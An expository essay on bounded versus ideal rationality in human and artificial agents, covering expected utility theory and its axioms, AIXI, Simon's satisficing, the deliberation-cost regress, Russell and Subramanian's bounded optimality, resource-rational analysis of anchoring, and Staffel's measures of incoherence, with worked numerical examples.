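# Bounded and ideal rationality in human and artificial agents

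## The ideally rational agent and what it leaves out

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. It centres on an ideal agent with consistent preferences and coherent probabilities (degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability). This agent always takes the act with the highest expected utility and spends no effort finding out which act that is. No person or machine fits this description. In 1955 the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the ideal agent with an account of the rational behaviour that organisms can manage with the information and computing power they have. His name for the subject, bounded rationality, now covers a large family of theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* surveys. A limited agent is any agent, human or artificial, with finite time,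 memory, computation and stock of ideas. Theories of bounded rationality leave room for dispute over whether such an agent is an imperfect copy of the ideal agent or a different kind of agent.

### Choosing by expected utility

Someone going on a long walk has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. This example and the numbers below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the walker prefers it to the others.

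| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An ideally rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and an agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the ideal agent takes the umbrella.

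The best choice depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose the utilities were 8 for the free walk, 4 for the encumbered one and 2 for getting wet. The order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. In the first version, the encumbered walk is halfway between the other two outcomes, so the walker would find it exactly as good as a fair coin toss between a soaking and a free walk. In the second, it is only a third of the way up from getting wet, so a one-in-three chance of the free walk is enough to match it. Since the actual chance of a dry day is 0.4, the walker should take the umbrella in the first version and leave it in the second. Decision theorists measure utility this way, by looking for the gamble that an agent finds exactly as good as a sure thing.

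### The axioms and their theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned this method of measurement into a theorem. They started from preferences among lotteries, prospects that yield known outcomes with known probabilities, and asked what such preferences must be like for the method to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms:

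- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse, whatever else it contains.

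Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected values rank all the lotteries as the agent does. They also needed a technical assumption that the agent cares only about the final probabilities of the prizes, not how many stages a lottery has. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the procedure as expected utility applied backwards, starting from the choices and recovering the utilities.

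All four axioms have some appeal, and philosophers have disputed each of them. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it poorer. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different. It is not obvious, for example, that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Continuity conflicts with many people's view that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, though these same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

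Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Given a choice between $2,400 for certain and a 100-ticket lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing, many people take the certain sum. Given a choice between a lottery in which 34 of the 100 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest, many of the same people choose the larger prize. The second pair of options is the first with a $2,400 prize on 66 tickets removed from both sides, so independence requires the two choices to match. No utility function over the sums of money yields both choices. Some theorists save the axiom by redescribing the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as worse than just winning nothing. But a theorist who may always redescribe the outcomes can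 make almost any behaviour fit the theory. Others, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak, give up the axiom and add a separate measure of the agent's attitude to risk.

The axioms don't describe what happens inside the agent. An agent that chose by ingrained rule, or by consulting an enormous list of lotteries already ranked, would satisfy them as well as one that multiplied probabilities by utilities. Inferring that an agent has a utility function from the fact that one fits its preferences requires a further premise, known as the Reality Condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility reports that several philosophers reject this premise. They argue that other descriptions fit the same preferences equally well, including some on which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent maximises something other than expected utility. A defender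 can reply that having a utility function just is having preferences that such a function fits. This reply is consistent, but the defender must then explain why this description is more useful than its rivals. Many economists were content to leave out the agent's reasoning and study choices alone, but Simon thought that this omission was what was wrong with the theory.

### Unknown probabilities and unknown worlds

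Lotteries come with their probabilities attached, and walks do not. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this in 1954, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, building on an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched in 1926. Savage distinguished states of the world, which the agent does not control (rain, no rain), from outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act is then a function that assigns an outcome to every state. From axioms on preferences among acts, and nothing else, Savage derived both a utility function u and a single probability function P, such that the agent ranks each act f by

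U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s).

An act's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the probability of each state times the utility of the outcome the act would produce in it. The probabilities are derived from the agent's choices between bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads considers rain more likely than heads.

The theorem requires Savage's agent to rank every possible act, meaning every assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could carry out. The umbrella problem has two states and three outcomes, which makes nine acts, one of which leaves the walker soaked whether or not it rains. Twenty states and ten outcomes would make 10²⁰ acts. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that if universal bliss is an outcome, there must be an act that brings it about in every state, even those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity.

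Savage's agent may begin with any coherent probabilities it likes. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed that freedom. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, joined the theory of sequential decisions to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, and named the resulting agent AIXI. It acts in an unknown environment, receives observations and rewards, and considers every computer program that could be producing them. It gives each policy p, a complete plan of what to do after any sequence of observations, the score

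score(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q).

The sum runs over all programs q that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far. ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and V(p, q) is the total reward that the policy would collect from now to the end of the agent's life if q were the real environment. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, observes the result and repeats the calculation. This is expected utility with weights based on program length in place of probabilities. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight, so simple hypotheses dominate. No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it would ever produce the observed history. Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) cites "partial proofs" of this claim.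 Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, later derived AIXI's principles from demands on an agent's external behaviour, as Savage had done for expected utility.

### What the ideal assumes away

The most obvious omission is the computation that the ideal requires. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, described a version of his agent that a computer could in principle run and that still outperforms any other agent limited to time t and size l. Its running time is roughly t × 2^l. Even for l = 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, that is about 10³⁰ times t. Some approximations need less computation. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes one that predicts with a far more tractable family of models and explores future actions by random sampling. The umbrella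 problem makes the ideal look undemanding because its computation is only two lines of arithmetic. The ideal agent also recognizes everything that follows from its beliefs, a condition that philosophers call logical omniscience.

The ideal agent also receives its options and hypotheses ready-made. The umbrella table contains only the two options that someone wrote down, but a walker might also wait an hour or ask a friend for a lift. The encyclopedia article *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1998) cites evidence against the ideal as a description of people, including that they fail to consider alternatives the situation does not suggest and often have to invent preferences for circumstances they had never conceived of. Savage himself saw that a practical decision-maker has to work with a "small world", a simplified model of the decision. AIXI avoids the difficulty only by considering every computable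 environment at once, which requires infinite computation.

The last omission is the agent's past. The axioms constrain an agent's preferences at a given moment, but they don't cover how it acquired them or what it has learned to do quickly. Real agents depend heavily on such learning. A chess novice may have to calculate at length to understand a position that an expert takes in almost at once. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses this example to show how earlier work reduces the work a task needs later. Chess programs also rely on earlier work, stored in trained parameters, books of opening moves and tables of results for endings with few pieces. The ideal agent needs none of these, since it can work everything out again without time or effort.

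Ignorance of the weather does not belong on this list. The ideal agent can know very little and still be ideal, because it represents what it does not know by probabilities and can calculate what it would gain by finding out. Suppose the walker could consult a perfect forecast. In the 60% of cases with rain she would take the umbrella and get 5, and in the rest she would leave it and get 10, for an expected utility of 7. Without the forecast the best she can do is 5, so the forecast is worth up to 2 units and no more. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser will always look at free evidence that may bear on its decision. (Economists have often assumed more than this. "Economic man" knows all his options and foresees all their consequences, which expected utility theory does not require.)

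Limits of computation can remain even when no information is missing. A chess player has all the relevant information on the board and may still not know the best move. More evidence would not help her, whereas an ideal agent would already know the move. Limits of conception arise when a possibility is missing from the agent's table, so that it has no probability, not even a low one. Calculating faster with the possibilities already in the table would not add the missing one. Limits of construction come from how evolution, training or habit has shaped the agent, which affects what it responds to and what it can no longer easily unlearn. Simon's phrase about organisms' access to information and their computational capacities groups limits of information with limits of computation. They need to be separated because the ideal theory has a complete treatment of missing information but, in its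 standard form, no treatment of the other limits.

### Three senses of "different in kind"

The question of whether limited agents differ in kind from the ideal one can be understood in three ways. The first is whether more time, memory or computing power would turn a limited agent into the ideal one. The second is whether the same norms apply to both, so that a departure from expected utility counts as a mistake in a person just as it would in the ideal agent. The third is whether both contain the same kinds of states, such as a utility function that the agent consults, or whether the limited agent at best behaves as if it had one. The representation theorems leave this third question open, for the reason critics of the Reality Condition give.

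The standard for judging a result is distinct from the advice for reaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality illustrates this with arithmetic. The axioms of arithmetic determine the right answer to a sum for both children and adults, yet a good course for a child differs from a good course for an adult, and neither consists in reciting the axioms. A limited agent might therefore be rightly judged by the ideal standard and still do badly by trying to follow it step by step.

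Chess shows how the answers can differ. One kind of program searches through possible continuations before each move. A neural network of the kind that Sunehag mentions is trained on the values that such a search assigns to moves, and can play strongly without searching. The ideal player knows the result of best play from every position. The same standard applies to all three: a move is good if it keeps the best result still within reach. Chess is finite, so the searching program would play perfectly with unlimited time and memory, and in terms of resources it differs from the ideal player only in degree. The network does a fixed amount of computation per move, so an extra hour would change nothing. Its structure differs too, since it works out no continuations as it plays and relies on parameters learned from earlier searches. A larger network with more training would play better, though,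 so the answer to the question about resources depends on whether the agent gets them when it chooses a move or beforehand.

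## Satisficing and bounded optimality

A chess player with a clock has to decide how long to think as well as where to move. An ideal agent doesn't face the first decision, because thinking takes it no time or effort. A theory for limited agents can simplify the decision until the agent is able to make it, as Simon did in 1955, or count the time and effort of thinking among the decision's consequences, as I. J. Good proposed. Good's approach leads to a regress, and an influential way around it is to ask which program is best for a given machine, rather than which act or deliberation is best.

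### Searching until something is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon saw no evidence that people work out expected utilities in choices of any complexity. His main simplification was to replace the scale of utilities with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the agent's aspiration level. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. In the procedure called satisficing, the agent looks for satisfactory outcomes, and then for an act whose possible outcomes are all among them. It takes the first such act it finds and stops searching.

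Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. He looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, whatever the opponent replied, and could choose a move in each position after examining fewer than 100 variations. A player who searches this way doesn't need a fine scale for scoring positions, only the ability to recognise a win. However, the test favoured a method that stops at the first clear win, because both positions contained a winning combination and most chess positions don't.

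Simon himself raised the objection that a two-valued scale rates $25,000 and $16,000 the same, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller only has to decide whether to accept the current one.

A satisficing seller's result depends heavily on her aspiration level. Suppose that offers fall evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, that a rejected buyer never returns, and that waiting for each offer costs $200. A seller who takes the first offer of $15,000 or more will wait for two offers on average and get $17,500, or $17,100 after waiting costs. If she holds out for $18,000, she will wait for five offers on average and get $19,000, or $18,000 after costs. If she holds out for $19,000, the average wait doubles to ten offers and she gets only $17,500 after costs. The best threshold is $18,000, because the next offer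 has a one-in-five chance of exceeding that amount, by $1,000 on average, and this expected gain of $200 equals the cost of waiting. A seller who uses this threshold is satisficing, and she is also maximising her expected money. But she needs to know the distribution of offers to find the threshold, and Simon wanted his agents to be able to manage without that kind of knowledge.

In a RAND Corporation draft with the same title, Simon (1953) suggested that an agent's aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also widen the set of options it is considering, and a more persistent agent does this more before lowering its aspirations. Both adjustments make it likely that the search will end with an acceptable option, but not that it will end with the best one available.

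Satisficing also works when an agent can't trade its goals off against each other. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and the pleasantness of the work can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth, a decision the completeness axiom would require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality describes a hybrid of satisficing and maximising in machine learning, where engineers maximise one measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and require the others, such as its running time, only to stay within set limits.

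Simon at first described people as agents who "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize" (1957), which suggests that they differ from the ideal only in resources. He also allowed that people's shortcuts may not be the best available to them, even given their limited computing power. He did not specify in his proposal which shortcuts would be best.

### The cost of deliberation and the regress

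Good complained in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. In 1971 he distinguished expected utility maximisation, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Suppose each minute of thought uses up 2 units of utility. A type II agent thinks for another minute if doing so would improve its decision by 3 units on average, but stops if the next minute would improve it by only 1.

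It is hard to know what another minute of deliberation would yield. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), read Good as asking for the best combination of deliberation and act for each decision. In chess, a type II player would examine whichever positions led it to the best move it could find within its time limit. But working out which positions those are may take more computation than the search itself. Good proposed a fairly simple, nearly practical rule for chess programs, but Russell and Subramanian describe it as far from optimal.

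Savage suspected that adding the cost of thinking to decision theory would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. The usual reason for suspicion is a regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, presents it with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could choose a sum straight away, or first choose a method for deciding on one. She could also stop to consider how to choose the method, and so on. The argument has four premises:

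1. Deliberation has costs, so a rational agent must choose well how to deliberate, as well as how to act.
2. Choosing well how to deliberate takes further deliberation.
3. This further deliberation has costs too.
4. Whatever requires the agent to choose well at one level requires it at every level.

So the agent would have to solve an endless series of problems before it could rationally save anything. Each problem is harder than the one before, and solving it usually brings less benefit.

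The philosopher Jon Elster rejected the second premise. He argued that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and act, and that it can do so rationally by satisficing. Thorstad agrees that the agent should stop but doesn't think satisficing explains why stopping is rational. A satisficer needs an aspiration level and an order in which to look at the options, and people often deliberate about both. Acting without deliberation also doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result.

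Other theorists accepted the whole series and looked for its limit. The economist Barton Lipman proved that the enlarged problems converge on one that includes every way of deliberating, though typically only after an uncountable number of steps. The best option in that final problem settles what to do at all the lower levels. Convergence shows that the theory is consistent, but it makes the theory less applicable to limited agents, since no one choosing a savings plan is responding to an uncountable hierarchy. According to Thorstad, the economist Philippe Mongin showed that a solution exists only if the agent's method of deliberation leads to the same act whatever the state of the world, which means that the method ignores evidence.

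Thorstad's own reply is to assess each level separately. An act is rational if no alternative has a higher expected utility. A way of deliberating is rational if no other way has a higher expected utility, counting its costs. The saver can meet either standard without first proving that she does, so she doesn't have to make an infinite series of other choices before choosing a sum. People also face only the first few of these problems, since nobody can act on twelfth-order considerations. This answers the claim that nothing would be rational for a limited agent to do, but Thorstad neither gives nor claims to give the saver a method for finding the best way to deliberate.

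### Good methods with bad results

Separating the levels implies that a rational method can lead to an irrational act, which some theorists of bounded rationality resist. Thorstad imagines a traveller who will book the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible rule, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and take a mediocre one near the top of her price range. She would probably reverse the choice if someone pointed it out, so she seems to have acted irrationally by following a rational method. The economist Frank Knight accepted this in 1921, writing that it can be rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

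Simon's later work avoids the paradox by judging an act by how it was chosen. He calls behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so the booking is rational after all. The philosopher Michael Slote reached the same verdict by lowering the standard for acts, which he held need only be good enough. But Slote's standard also permits a seller to turn down a higher price for her house when getting it would involve no delay, risk or effort. It is hard to see what could make that rational, since she could give away any money she didn't want.

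Thorstad argues against Simon using a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. They seem to read "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00" and subtract. Checking every quick answer with explicit arithmetic would prevent such mistakes, but it would waste a lot of effort on answers that were already right. A sensible policy for checking therefore lets some errors through. There is some evidence that people monitor their answers well here, since they take longer and feel less sure of their answers on such problems than on versions with no tempting wrong answer. So the decision not to check may have been rational. On Simon's view, the answer of 10 cents would then be rational too, whereas Thorstad can say that the checking policy was rational but the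 answer was not.

A defender of Simon could reply that a mistake is not always irrational, since a well-judged bet can lose. This reply fits the puzzle less well, because the bettor did not know how the bet would turn out, while the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. However, judging the answer by what follows from that information holds people to the standard of an ideal agent, which many theorists of bounded rationality dispute.

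### From acts to programs

Russell and Subramanian thought that Good had chosen the wrong thing to optimise. They compared four notions of rationality as possible foundations for AI.

| Notion | What has to be optimal | In chess with a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | each act, at the moment it is due | the best move, with no delay |
| Calculative rationality | the act that the agent eventually settles on, judged as of the start of its deliberation | the right move, perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late |
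| Metalevel rationality | the deliberation behind each act | the best search that fits the time limit, with no time spent on choosing the search |
| Bounded optimality | the program that produces both deliberation and acts | the program with the best expected results on this computer |

Metalevel rationality is another name for Good's type II rationality. The case for bounded optimality depends on distinguishing an agent function from an agent program. An agent function specifies what the agent does at any given moment for every sequence of observations up to that moment. While the agent is still thinking, it does nothing. An agent program is the code that runs on some machine M. Every program produces an agent function. An agent function is feasible on M if some program running on M produces it, and many agent functions are not feasible.

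Feasibility is a stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible only if some program on the machine M gives it at the right time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would eventually find the best move in each position, but its actual behaviour in a timed game would be to make no move and lose on time.

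A recent result in complexity theory gives one reason to expect that perfectly rational behaviour will seldom be feasible. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considered an agent that knows what process generates a signal but has to work out what the signal implies. An investor reading a company's accounts can be in this position. Under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm chooses optimally for every such process and signal, unless a single act is best in every state of the world. The umbrella problem has no such act. The result holds even with only two possible signals. It concerns the worst case, so the signals a particular agent meets may still be easy to interpret. Liu also shows that when the number of possible signals is limited, random sampling can perform well on average, though short of the exact optimum.

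Russell and Subramanian evaluate an agent function f by its expected utility over a set of environments:

V(f) = Σ p(E) × U(f, E).

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E, and U(f, E) is the utility of the history that results when the agent behaves according to f in E. Their fifth definition says that a perfectly rational agent has the function

f* = the f with the highest V(f), among all agent functions.

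Their sixth says that a bounded-optimal agent has the program

l* = the l with the highest V(l, M), among all programs that run on M.

V(l, M) is the value of the agent function that program l produces when it runs on machine M. Both definitions use expected utility and differ only in what they maximise over. The utility function belongs to whoever sets the task. The agent need not represent it, so a bounded-optimal agent's internal structure can differ completely from the ideal agent's. Only finitely many programs can fit on a finite machine, so one of them must do at least as well as all the others.

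### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with an agent that has three decision procedures. Each has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward of the act it recommends. Procedure r₁ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r₂ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r₃ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. At the deadline, the agent follows the best procedure that has finished, or gets no reward if none has.

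With a known deadline of 7 seconds, the agent should run r₃ alone, which finishes just in time and is worth 0.7. Running r₁ and then r₂ also takes 7 seconds but is worth only 0.5. Russell and Subramanian prove that running a single procedure is optimal when the deadline is known, or when there is no deadline but each second used reduces the value by a fixed amount.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent gets no warning.

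| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| r₂ | 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r₃ | 7 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| r₁, r₂, r₃ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

In the full sequence, the agent has only r₁'s answer if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds (probability 0.5), and it has r₂'s answer if the deadline is later than that (probability 0.3). It never gets an answer from r₃. The procedure with the highest quality is therefore no longer the best program. But the sequence only ties with r₂ alone, so these numbers do not show that a sequence can beat every procedure run alone.

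The tie comes from the choice of numbers. Running a quick procedure before a slow one gives the agent an answer to use if the deadline arrives before the slow one finishes, but it also delays the better answer. With a uniform deadline, these effects cancel if both procedures have the same quality per second, and all three procedures here have 0.1 per second. If r₁ had a quality of 0.3 instead, running r₁ and then r₂ would be worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, more than any single procedure.

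Quick procedures often give more quality per second, because accuracy tends to rise steeply with computing time at first and then level off. Russell and Subramanian assumed such a curve when they simulated a machine that reads zip codes on letters and must finish each letter before the next arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks of different speeds to choose from. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable.

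The three procedures also illustrate why more resources may not turn a limited agent into the ideal one. On a machine twice as fast, r₂ alone would be worth 0.375 and r₃ alone 0.455, so the agent needs a different program to make full use of the extra speed. No program made from these procedures can be worth more than 0.7, the quality of r₃, however fast the machine. If a better act exists that none of the procedures would recommend, the agent cannot find it just by running them faster.

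### What happens to the regress

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program it has. It doesn't choose that program, so it has no need to deliberate about which one to choose. The program may well include steps for deciding how long to think. These steps take time, but V(l, M) already accounts for it because it measures how well the agent does in real time. This blocks the regress at its second premise. The agent can deliberate in the best way available to it without having worked out that it is the best way.

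A person or machine still has to find the program, which is usually much harder than making any one decision. A computer with eight megabytes of memory, the size in Russell and Subramanian's chess example, has about 67 million bits, so it can hold any of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. They did not claim to know which one plays the best chess. They could efficiently find the best sequence for the mail sorter because they only had to arrange ready-made networks whose speed and accuracy they knew.

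A designer with limited time also has to decide how long to keep looking for a better program, so the regress could start again there. The definition of bounded optimality still holds, because a best program for the machine exists whether or not anyone finds it. But a designer can't be sure of finding it, or even of knowing how far short a design falls. The search can rely partly on learning instead of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian proved that if the designer learns the procedures and estimates their quality from experience, the program will probably fall short of the best by at most the error in the procedures plus twice the error in the estimates.

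They also proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, given a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match every rival, even in very complex environments. One way to meet it without knowing how long the agent will have is to run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8. A machine faster by a fixed factor makes up for not knowing the deadline. With the three procedures above, this method runs r₁ twice and then r₃, which takes 2.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. At every moment, the agent has an answer at least as good as the one that r₁ followed by r₂ would have given it on the original machine.

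More resources do not always improve the outcome when several agents interact. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Over a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited resources defect throughout, because they reason backwards from the last round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that if the players are simple machines with a limited number of internal states, and that number is not too large compared with the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Extra memory could therefore leave both players worse off.

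### Resource-rational analysis

Bounded optimality began as a standard for engineers, but cognitive scientists have turned it into a method for explaining human thought, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) set out in *Resource-Rational Analysis*. The researcher first describes the problem that a mental ability solves and its ideal solution, then specifies which procedures the mind could use to approximate this solution, what resources they use and how much accuracy is worth. From these assumptions, the researcher derives the procedure that best balances accuracy against use of resources, and tests its predictions against what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the analysis.

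One of its best-known applications is to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they started from. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who had seen it stop at 65. The wheel obviously carried no information about the United Nations, and the result became a standard example of irrationality.

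But we would expect an efficient estimator to be somewhat biased towards its starting point. Suppose its first guess is 16 units too low and each adjustment halves the remaining error. It loses 1 point for each unit of error and 3 points for each adjustment. With no adjustments it loses 16 points. One adjustment reduces the total loss to 8 + 3 = 11 points and two reduce it to 4 + 6 = 10, but a third raises it to 2 + 9 = 11. The estimator should stop after two adjustments, with an answer that is still 4 units too low. If it lost only 1.5 points for each adjustment, it should make three and end up 2 units too low. An efficient estimator should therefore adjust less when time is more valuable and more when errors are more serious.

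Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*. In two experiments, they controlled what people knew about the quantity they were estimating, varied the cost of time and the cost of error separately, and let people spend as long as they liked. People adjusted less when time cost more and adjusted more when errors cost more, whether they generated the starting number themselves or were given it. This is good evidence that anchoring depends on these costs, but weaker evidence that people stop adjusting at the best point, since almost any theory on which people try harder when more is at stake would predict effects in the same direction. The result is also in tension with Tversky and Kahneman's report that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in their own experiment.

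A more general objection is that a theorist can always find costs that make a behaviour optimal, in the extreme case by assuming that whatever the person did had a low cost and every alternative had a high one. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes an old example, the Bayesian "lore" that every apparent exception to Good's principle about free evidence involves a hidden cost of learning. Many economists likewise treat limited agents as utility maximisers whose constraints have not yet been fully described. Lieder and Griffiths's last step, which lets researchers revise their assumptions after a failed prediction, seems to leave them free to do the same.

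The reply is that researchers must establish the costs independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. They can measure the costs in a different task or set them directly, as the anchoring experiments did with the penalties for delay and error. A model with costs fixed in this way can fail. This reply works for individual models, but less well for the general claim that human thought makes the best use of limited resources, because when a model fails, a supporter can always blame its assumptions about which procedures the mind has available. Russell and Subramanian avoided this problem with the mail sorter by stipulating its 40 networks and their running times, but no one has a comparable list for the brain.

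## Whether limited agents should approximate the ideal

Resource-rational analysis compares people's thinking with the best that a mind with the same limits could do. An older approach compares it with what the ideal agent would think, whatever the person's limits. The same judgment can be rational by one standard and irrational by the other, so anyone who calls a judgment irrational needs to say which standard they are using.

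### Blaming the agent or the theory

In 1996 the philosopher Edward Stein called the older approach the Standard Picture of rationality. On this view, being rational just means having consistent beliefs and coherent probabilities and preferences. According to The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds*, mid-twentieth-century economists thought people more or less met these requirements, but later experiments produced a great deal of evidence that they don't.

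The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes one of the best-known experiments, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. People read about Linda, a 31-year-old former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. About 85% judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This judgment breaks a law of probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

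Many theorists in the 1970s and 1980s concluded that human thought is often irrational. Others attribute at least some of the results behind this conclusion to flaws in the Standard Picture, the theory of rationality people were judged against. It applies the same standards to a toddler, an adult and a toad, although nobody thinks all three should perform the same physical actions. Some of these critics want separate standards for limited agents. A more radical criticism is that the ideal is undefined for most real agents.

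### Coming closer to coherence

Defenders of the ideal often compare it to an idealised model in physics. Students first learn how forces work without friction or air resistance, and add these later. A philosopher could likewise work out what an agent without limits should believe, then judge limited agents by how close they come. On this view, a reflective adult who checks many of her beliefs for consistency would be more rational than a child who checks only a few, though neither can check them all.

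The laws of probability divide degrees of belief into coherent and incoherent ones but don't rank the incoherent ones, which include nearly everyone's. The philosopher Julia Staffel set out to provide such a ranking. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015), she addressed the objection that norms people can't follow have no force for them. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of her later book, illustrates the problem with an unproven mathematical theorem. Most people would understandably give it a probability of 0.5, whereas an ideal agent would be certain of it.

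In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) represents an agent's degrees of belief as a list of numbers and measures how far the list is from the nearest coherent one. Suppose a walker gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain a probability of 0.3. These add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1. The nearest coherent pair, by the usual straight-line measure, is 0.8 and 0.2.

One reason to move closer to coherence is to lose less money. This walker would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $1.20 and return $1 whatever the weather, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. If her probabilities added up to 1.1, she would lose 10 cents. Staffel shows that, for bets of a standard size, more incoherent agents stand to lose more in this way.

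Another reason is accuracy. We can measure the error of each probability by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and then add up the errors.

| Probabilities of rain and no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry | Average error if it rains on 90% of such days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (original) | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (nearest coherent pair) | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
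| 0.7 and 0.3 (lowering only the first) | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

Moving to the nearest coherent pair makes the walker more accurate in both kinds of weather, and so does moving only halfway, to 0.85 and 0.25. Staffel proves a similar result for any incoherent degrees of belief. Under some way of measuring distance, the agent could become less incoherent step by step, and each step would improve its accuracy in every possible state of the world and reduce its exposure to sure losses.

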